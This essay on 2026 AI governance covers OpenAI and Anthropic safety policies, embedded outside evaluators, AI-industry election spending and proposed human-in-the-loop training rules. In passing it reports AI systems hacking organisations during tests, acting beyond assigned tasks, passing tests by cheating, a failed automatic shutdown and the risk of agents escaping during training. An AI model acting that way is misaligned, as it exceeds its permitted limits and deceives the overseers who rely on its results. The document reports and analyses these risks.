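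His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows how to show, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies could continue dangerous work with the auditors' approval. September's incident gives some support to both sides. The safety case helped OpenAI identify what had failed, but only after somebody there had accepted a false assumption.

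Under OpenAI's guidelines, the leader of the research, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a safety case. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to refuse isn't all at one level of management. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that an internal advisory group may review the company's decisions about risk and that the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

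That committee has become more independent since 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that its original members included Altman and several of the managers whose work it was judging. Altman has since left the committee, and OpenAI has promised state attorneys general that it will have the power to halt a release. *Obsolete* also described OpenAI's safety governance as increasingly opaque, and outsiders can't easily tell how often the committee has disagreed with management.

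Outside bodies have expertise but little authority. METR and Redwood can look for weaknesses when OpenAI gives them access. Britain's AI Security Institute offers to help companies develop technical standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027. An independent judge would need access to the evidence before a training run began, and the power to block the run if the evidence was weak.

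## Anthropic: support for regulation and a weaker pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has hoped since its founding in 2021 that competitors would copy its precautions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a law that would let the government block his company's models. But in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards fell behind.

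### Why a cautious company wants to lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking himself whether he should work on AI at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended on how people built the technology, so a careful company could make other companies' AI safer as well as its own. It could publish safety techniques for others to use, attract talented people with its responsible practices and tell the public about the risks. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

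He gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

Amodei is not a neutral source on his theory, but some outside evidence supports it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic introduced became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. In September 2026, on the day Amodei announced Anthropic's new commitment on outside evaluators, Altman promised to match it.

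Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. The strategy is also expensive. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, so the commitments equal roughly 13 years of revenue.

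Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it isn't about to run out of money, and its revenue had grown by 47% in three months. But the commitments only make sense if it keeps growing, which gives its leaders a strong reason not to fall behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads Anthropic as telling investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Amodei has called the full version of this, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. Anthropic could pursue self-improvement without contradicting him by keeping people involved, but its business would still depend on getting close to what he warns about.

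### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of precautions for increasingly dangerous capabilities. GovAI explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

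Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Its commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | Its models' capabilities outrun its safeguards | It has a significant lead but can't make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument and Anthropic's precautions are weaker |
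| Whether competitors' conduct matters | No | Yes |
| When it may continue | It has adequate safeguards | It can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead; in the second case, it has matched its competitors' precautions |
| If one competitor adopts a better precaution | No separate rule | Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it if the cost is similar, but won't necessarily delay |

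Anthropic says it made the change because the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

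The new promises do not require Anthropic to delay in the situation it is most likely to face, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then have no significant lead to give up, and the competitors it would have to match would not all be careful. Even when Anthropic does lead, it can continue once the lead has gone. Amodei says the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this promise would rarely delay Anthropic by more than a few months.

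thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Many expect Anthropic to make some effort from now on, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

The critics are right that a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, and that competition makes it expensive. But the old promise was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic decided whether its own safeguards were adequate, just as DuPont had decided what counted as reputable evidence against CFCs, and Anthropic's board could rewrite the policy. The February change mainly removed the embarrassment the company would have suffered by breaking a clear public promise during a race.

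In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies are creating anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy make the final decision.

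METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in the first of these reports and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Part of the evidence came from a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. But an unfavourable review doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

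Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for the acceleration of AI research, the one that was supposed to matter most. It based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, although it wasn't certain. Under version 3.0, this would probably not have required a delay, because Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that neither OpenAI nor Google would soon reach the same point.

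### What Anthropic did in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Its staff found this by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had admitted its own attack on Hugging Face nine days earlier, and that admission may have prompted Anthropic's review. Over the summer Anthropic also halted some evaluations and RL environments.

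The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement on slowing development that Dawn Song and other AI employees had signed. Endorsing it required little of either company, because the signers had asked the government to act and neither company had to slow down by itself.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had changed his mind because AI systems were starting to help build their successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of agents could do outside its assigned task. He thought more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. Slowing down might gain a year or two for alignment research, testing, and learning to see what is happening inside a model.

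His plan had three parts, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
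3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while the United States keeps advanced chips from China.

Anthropic committed only to the first part. Meanwhile, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

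On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. He said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

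Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This second group is about 2% of a workforce of roughly 5,300, although moving senior people probably affects the company's research more than the percentage suggests. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

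Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible worry about one had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of concern for safety than OpenAI's pauses, each of which followed an incident. Anthropic also did more than its policy seems to have required, which counts against the critics who expected it to do nothing that would interfere with its business.

The sacrifice was still limited. Mythos 5.2 was only about three weeks old when Anthropic announced the pause in releases, so customers had a new model to buy. If METR is right about the company's speed, Anthropic could lose six weeks out of six months and still make as much progress as it used to in nine. And this delay applied only to pretraining.

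The announcement also came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Announcing the delay before the IPO might have lowered the share price, so Anthropic's leaders didn't have to show how much money they would give up. The founders still face some risk, because they can't sell most of their shares for up to a year. Investors also had some warning. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make the company's systems safe and said it would not bend to "either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

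### What the evaluators can see

By mid-October Anthropic had given its first outside evaluators access. Six people from METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

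METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR can then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

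These terms are more generous than those METR had for a separate project, its November report on the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed a lot from that report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that some of the removed findings were among those that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic could make the same argument about the embedded evaluators' work, since evidence that a company's research is dangerously fast may also show how it became fast.

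Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of inspectors, with rotating staff and decades of experience. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and see whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

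METR's researchers can criticise a training run in public, but the reported terms don't let them stop it, whereas a bank inspector is backed by a regulator that can give the bank orders. Amodei's proposed law would give regulators the power to block a release, or even training and use inside the company, if the risk was unacceptable. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models.

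Even without any power to intervene, the evaluators can see whether a bad alignment result changes what Anthropic does next or is only published, which can't be learned from the published research. METR has already criticised Anthropic in public, so there is some reason to think it would report what it saw.

### The trust, the founders and the shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public mission and the interests of the people the company affects. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic has warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for this reason.

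The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in it. The trust elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. It can't dismiss Amodei, but those four directors, as a majority of the board, presumably could. Under version 3.0 of the safety policy, the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so the trustees couldn't veto a weaker pledge and would have to replace directors instead.

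The seven founders separately hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, through a company they own together. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each remaining founder has one vote on how to use this block. Thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If the trust's directors tried to stop a release that Amodei wanted, the outcome could therefore depend on the staff. OpenAI's directors lost a similar fight in 2023 once it was clear that employees might follow Altman to Microsoft.

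Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its chairman, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They may well ask good questions, but like Zuckerberg they would have to rely on others' technical judgement.

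Public shareholders can't change much by voting. Together they hold 49.9% of the votes on general matters, so they lose whenever the founders' block votes against them, and they have no say over the trust's four directors. They can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for its computing bills.

Google and Amazon may have more influence than any of them. Each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offering price, mostly in non-voting shares. Anthropic has also agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's computing services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them. Microsoft had the same kind of leverage over OpenAI in 2023.

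Anthropic's structure protects its leaders from investors who want faster releases, since nobody can vote the founders out for refusing to hurry. It gives the public less protection if the leaders themselves want to move faster. The trust would then be the main obstacle inside the company, and the founders might be able to overrule it.

### Does Anthropic want rules to hinder its rivals?

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would protect it from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. LeCun made this accusation while at Meta. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said that rules for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write them and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but not for aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom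 Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic replies that the laws it supports exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that the California and New York laws place their main burdens only on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that this spares them the cost of compliance. Large customers might, for example, ask every supplier to meet the same standards.

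Amodei's defenders also point to his consistency. Ojha says in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so he didn't invent them to protect a lead. His demands have become stricter as Anthropic has grown. It used to back laws that mainly required companies to disclose what they were doing. Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. According to The Decoder, he called for compulsory outside tests and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aircraft must pass inspection before they fly.

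Amodei's proposed power to block AI models would threaten Anthropic's main product, so the simplest version of the charge that he supports regulation out of commercial self-interest is hard to believe. The charge is more plausible for some of his other proposals. He wants measures against unauthorised distillation, which would stop rivals from training cheaply on Claude's answers, and restrictions on the chips that Chinese competitors can buy. A shared limit on the pace of AI development could also help Anthropic, because a company near the front loses less when all companies have to slow down together.

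Amodei has proposed a speed limit for the whole industry that is much stricter than the one Anthropic follows alone. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on its successors, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The reasoning is the same as in version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy. Most of the caution he recommends therefore depends on Congress. Anthropic has made political donations to support its position, while OpenAI's president has helped to fund the other side.

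## Political spending by AI companies in the 2026 US elections

Most of the AI industry's election money went through two networks of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. They may not give to candidates, so they mainly buy advertisements for or against them. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that override state laws, while the other, Public First, wants stricter oversight.

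### Who paid for the two networks

The political network Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its main donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that the network's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. But The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network* reported that its organisers said at the launch that they wanted "sensible guardrails", not deregulation. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

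Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First also has an arm for each party, plus a non-profit, Public First Action, which doesn't disclose its donors, though Anthropic disclosed its own donations. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections, and that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own.

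Meta created its own super PACs for state elections. By February 2026, it planned to put $20 million into one based in California and $45 million into another, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
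| Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | Leading the Future | $50 million paid | Personal and company | Reuters |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million paid, another $25 million promised and withdrawn | Personal | Reuters |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | At least $40 million paid | Company | Reuters |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million paid | Personal | Sledge |
| Meta | Its own super PACs | $65 million planned | Company | Los Angeles Times |

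Leading the Future had less money than its announcements suggested. In April 2026 it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its filings showed receipts of $25 million for the first quarter of that year, on top of the $50.8 million for 2025 given in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By the end of the campaign it had spent at least $54 million and had just over $20 million left, which also suggests that it had received about $75 million. Some of the rest of the $140 million may have gone to an affiliated non-profit, and some was probably pledged but never paid.

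OpenAI says the Brockmans gave as private individuals, but Brockman withdrew his second $25 million amid heavy pressure from the company's employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Staff may have more influence over a company's political position than its critics assume, at least when the company can't easily replace them.

Anthropic's condition restricts the use of its own money more than it restricts Public First's overall spending. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that the group had received $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. If the group wanted to spend $40 million on public education and $40 million on elections, it could use Anthropic's money for education and everyone else's for elections, and the condition would change nothing. The non-profit did pay for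 campaigning, passing nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

The largest personal donors spent much more outside the two networks. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler count $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, mainly for Republicans. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, spent more than $445 million. These donors have many political interests besides AI, so we can't treat all of this as spending on AI regulation.

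Outsiders can more easily find out who funded the super PACs than what the money bought. American Mission and Think Big paid most of their expenses through two new Delaware companies, which hired the advertisers and consultants. Birnbaum (2026) reports that Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission about this in May. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The commission had too few members to act on the complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation.

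### A method from the cryptocurrency industry

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024, and the two share a strategist, Josh Vlasto. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races that year, part of it to defeat a few prominent critics. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a progressive running for the Senate in California, and $40 million helping to unseat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator who led the banking committee.

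They also supported candidates of both parties who were friendly or might become so, many of whom were going to win anyway. White says in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that the crypto super PACs give fairly small sums to near-certain winners to gain their loyalty and improve the PACs' own success rate. A major law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, followed the 2024 election.

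Attacks can also influence politicians other than their targets. In WYSU's report, White argues that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. A legislator who sees a colleague lose may quietly drop a bill, which would not appear in campaign filings.

The advertisements are usually about something other than the AI industry. In Texas, American Mission called Chris Gober, an ally of President Trump, a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In Manhattan, Think Big attacked a Democrat for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from Trump's immigration authorities. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future. When the advertisements avoid AI, a victory doesn't show that voters agree with the donors about it.

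### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the Democrat in Manhattan, was a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the race for the 12th congressional district, which is so strongly Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who wins.

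According to one early advertisement, AI laws like Bores's would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Other advertisements, sent by text message and mail, called him a hypocrite on immigration. Bores said the claims were false and that he had left Palantir because of its immigration work.

Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a slightly higher total, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him. A separate super PAC, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million supporting Bores.

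On 23 June Bores came second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim a victory. But Bores's supporters spent roughly twice as much as the network that attacked him, so the result is poor evidence that money decided the race. Its advertisements also seem to have made him better known in a crowded field.

The result probably changed little about how the district's representative will vote on AI, because Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future hadn't attacked him. The network may have wanted to warn other politicians. Its campaign showed them that sponsoring an AI law could attract millions of dollars of hostile advertising, but also that rival donors might spend even more in response. The race also mobilised AI safety advocates and led to the protests that cost the network Brockman's second donation.

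### The retreat and the November results

The AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but much less afterwards. By late October, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future still had $34 million and spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, it told TechCrunch that money does more in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and shape his or her ideas about AI policy. This is reasonable, since fewer people vote in primaries. But Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, thinks the companies underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. Candidates may have come to see the industry's support as a burden. In a three-state survey commissioned by a group that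 opposes Leading the Future, about three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future made one large exception. American Mission and a new affiliate, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. But Democrats also won in other places that usually vote Republican, so we can't tell whether the AI money helped Graham, hurt her or did neither.

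Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit counted the results, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future had a higher success rate mostly because it chose safe seats. Public First's winners include Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California and will know more about AI than most new members of Congress.

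The two networks' own totals, at least $54 million and more than $63 million, add up to about $117 million. White's tracker counted only $79 million in AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. The networks' totals probably include other spending, such as on state campaigns and advertisements about policy.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

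The Fairshake method depends on politicians' fear of industry money, and that fear probably weakened in November. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of Congress. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be much more afraid of voters than of the industry's money.

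Voters also had concerns other than alignment. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and many worried about their electricity bills and jobs. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Some candidates, such as Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, mentioned the risk of human extinction. But a member of Congress could satisfy many of these voters by making data centres pay for their own power, without asking whether the models were safe.

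### Lobbying in Washington

After an election, companies can still influence Congress by lobbying its members. The Project On Government Oversight, an independent watchdog, put lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. This was 61% more than a year earlier and a record for each company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

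In their filings, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, for a total of $5.79 million, which is $1.7 million less than POGO's total. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia used a definition from tax law and the other two used the one in the lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't by themselves explain the difference.

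AI developers still spend less on lobbying than older technology companies. In the second quarter Meta spent $5.99 million, about five times as much as OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta also lobbies on issues affecting its social networks, so not all of this spending concerned AI.

*AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June over cybersecurity concerns, and that rules for releasing new models became one of the main subjects of lobbying. The halt gave AI developers a specific reason to lobby more. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, thinks companies were trying to deter regulation as well as win government support for their growth.

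Lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company raised but not the side it took. OpenAI discussed copyright, safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Antitrust protection could help companies warn one another about dangerous behaviour or agree to slow down, which Amodei says is legally difficult now. It could also help them coordinate for their own benefit. Outsiders would need to see what OpenAI asked for to know which was more likely.

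We can't usefully compare these sums with spending on safety. OpenAI has published the computing cost of monitoring its models, and Anthropic has said how many employees it moved to safety work, but neither figure is in dollars. Revenue is a more useful comparison. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, which it takes in about every five hours at its third-quarter rate. A company of this size can afford political spending so easily that we can infer little from even a record amount about how strongly its leaders feel.

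### What the donors say they want

Leading the Future defends itself by saying it wants one national rule instead of fifty different ones. A good argument for this is that developers sell the same model in every state. Carson, at Public First, accepts that Congress could reasonably override state laws if it adopted a comprehensive set of its own. Both networks also support some protections for children.

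Vlasto denies that Leading the Future opposes state laws as such, and points out that it supported the RAISE Act, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). But the group supported the Act only after New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties. Leading the Future then spent $8 million against Bores, largely because he had wanted the stronger version. The weaker Act was closer to California's law, which makes the patchwork of state laws less of a problem. But New York still had its own law, so the network must also have cared about how strict it was.

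The 2025 attempt to stop state regulation is also hard to reconcile with the defence. Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI took part in that push, according to *Silicon Valley is pouring millions into pro-AI PACs to sway midterms*. Suspending state laws creates a national rule only if Congress also writes one. A year later, Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, still saw little effort to write federal standards before the election.

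Leading the Future supported candidates with differing positions on AI. Reuters found that Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state both opposed "heavy-handed" regulation, and that Andy Barr in Kentucky wanted to block state AI laws. McAdams wanted federal safeguards. Many others had said little about AI, so the group may have supported them to gain access.

After the election, the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore a broad coalition. That requirement helps anyone who prefers no law, because 41 senators can usually block a bill. If the donors also stopped the states from regulating AI, they could avoid strict rules without winning a vote on a national law.

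Leading the Future seems willing to accept regulation only if it is light. Its defence would be more convincing if it published a federal bill with duties and penalties as strong as those in the original RAISE Act and then spent money on candidates who promised to vote for it.

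## A rule requiring a human in the training loop

In September 2026 Ro Khanna, whose congressional district covers part of Silicon Valley, called for a ban on "AI that isn't being trained anymore by human beings". He said nobody could build such a system yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. But people already do very little of the scoring when companies train their models. Khanna's ban could cover most current training or none of it, depending on what counts as training by human beings.

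### From human ratings to automatic checks

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked a model's answers to some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict what the contractors would prefer. This second model then scored the main model's answers over about 256,000 episodes (attempts at a task) of reinforcement learning. So even in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores came from software trained to imitate people's rankings.

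Later that year Anthropic replaced some of those examples too. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) wrote a short list of principles for harmless behaviour. Their model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, and they trained it on the rewritten versions. It then produced pairs of answers, and an AI model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. They used those choices to train the scoring model. People still rated how helpful the answers were, but they now controlled harmlessness mainly by writing the principles.

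For mathematics and programming, developers can rely on automatic checks instead. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, this way. DeepSeek avoided a trained scoring model because R1-Zero might have learned to exploit it.

People still decide a great deal under automatic checking, since they choose the tasks and write the tests. But they don't see most of what the model does, which makes it harder to notice when a model passes a test by cheating.

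### Five rules that share a name

A law could put people into this process at different points, and each version would guard against a different failure.

| Rule | What it should prevent | What an inspector could observe | How a company could comply on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| People score outputs | Rewarding answers that satisfy software but that people would reject | The ratings, who gave them and how long each took | Have people click through outputs in seconds, or give their scores almost no weight |
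| People write or approve the scoring rule | Training towards a goal that nobody chose | Each version of the rule and who approved it | Approve thousands of lines written by an AI, or a rule so vague that the AI grader decides everything |
| People sign off at checkpoints | Continuing a run despite bad test results | Test results, dates, signatures and any refusals | Hold the review after the important decisions, or choose signers who can't afford to refuse |
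| People monitor a run and can stop it | Damage during training, such as an agent escaping onto the internet | Alerts, response times and shutdown drills | Employ one person to watch an alarm that rarely sounds |
| No AI develops its successor without human direction | People losing control of AI research | Who set the goals, and which agents changed the training code | Have a person type a one-line goal and call it direction |

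Politicians have mostly not tried to regulate how individual outputs are scored. Summaries of the main 2026 bills focus mainly on approvals, shutdowns and self-improvement. Human approval of scoring rules has more support inside the companies. People at Anthropic write the constitution that guides Claude's training, and under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers would remove tasks that reward cheating.

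OpenAI's proposal for safety cases would also require people to sign off before a company continued a frontier training run. A bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in 2026 would go further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had procedures for reviewing models, and the agency would then monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life.

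The closest proposal for monitoring is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to do so, POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported. But a kill switch only helps if somebody notices a reason to use it and the switch then works, which OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed to do in September.

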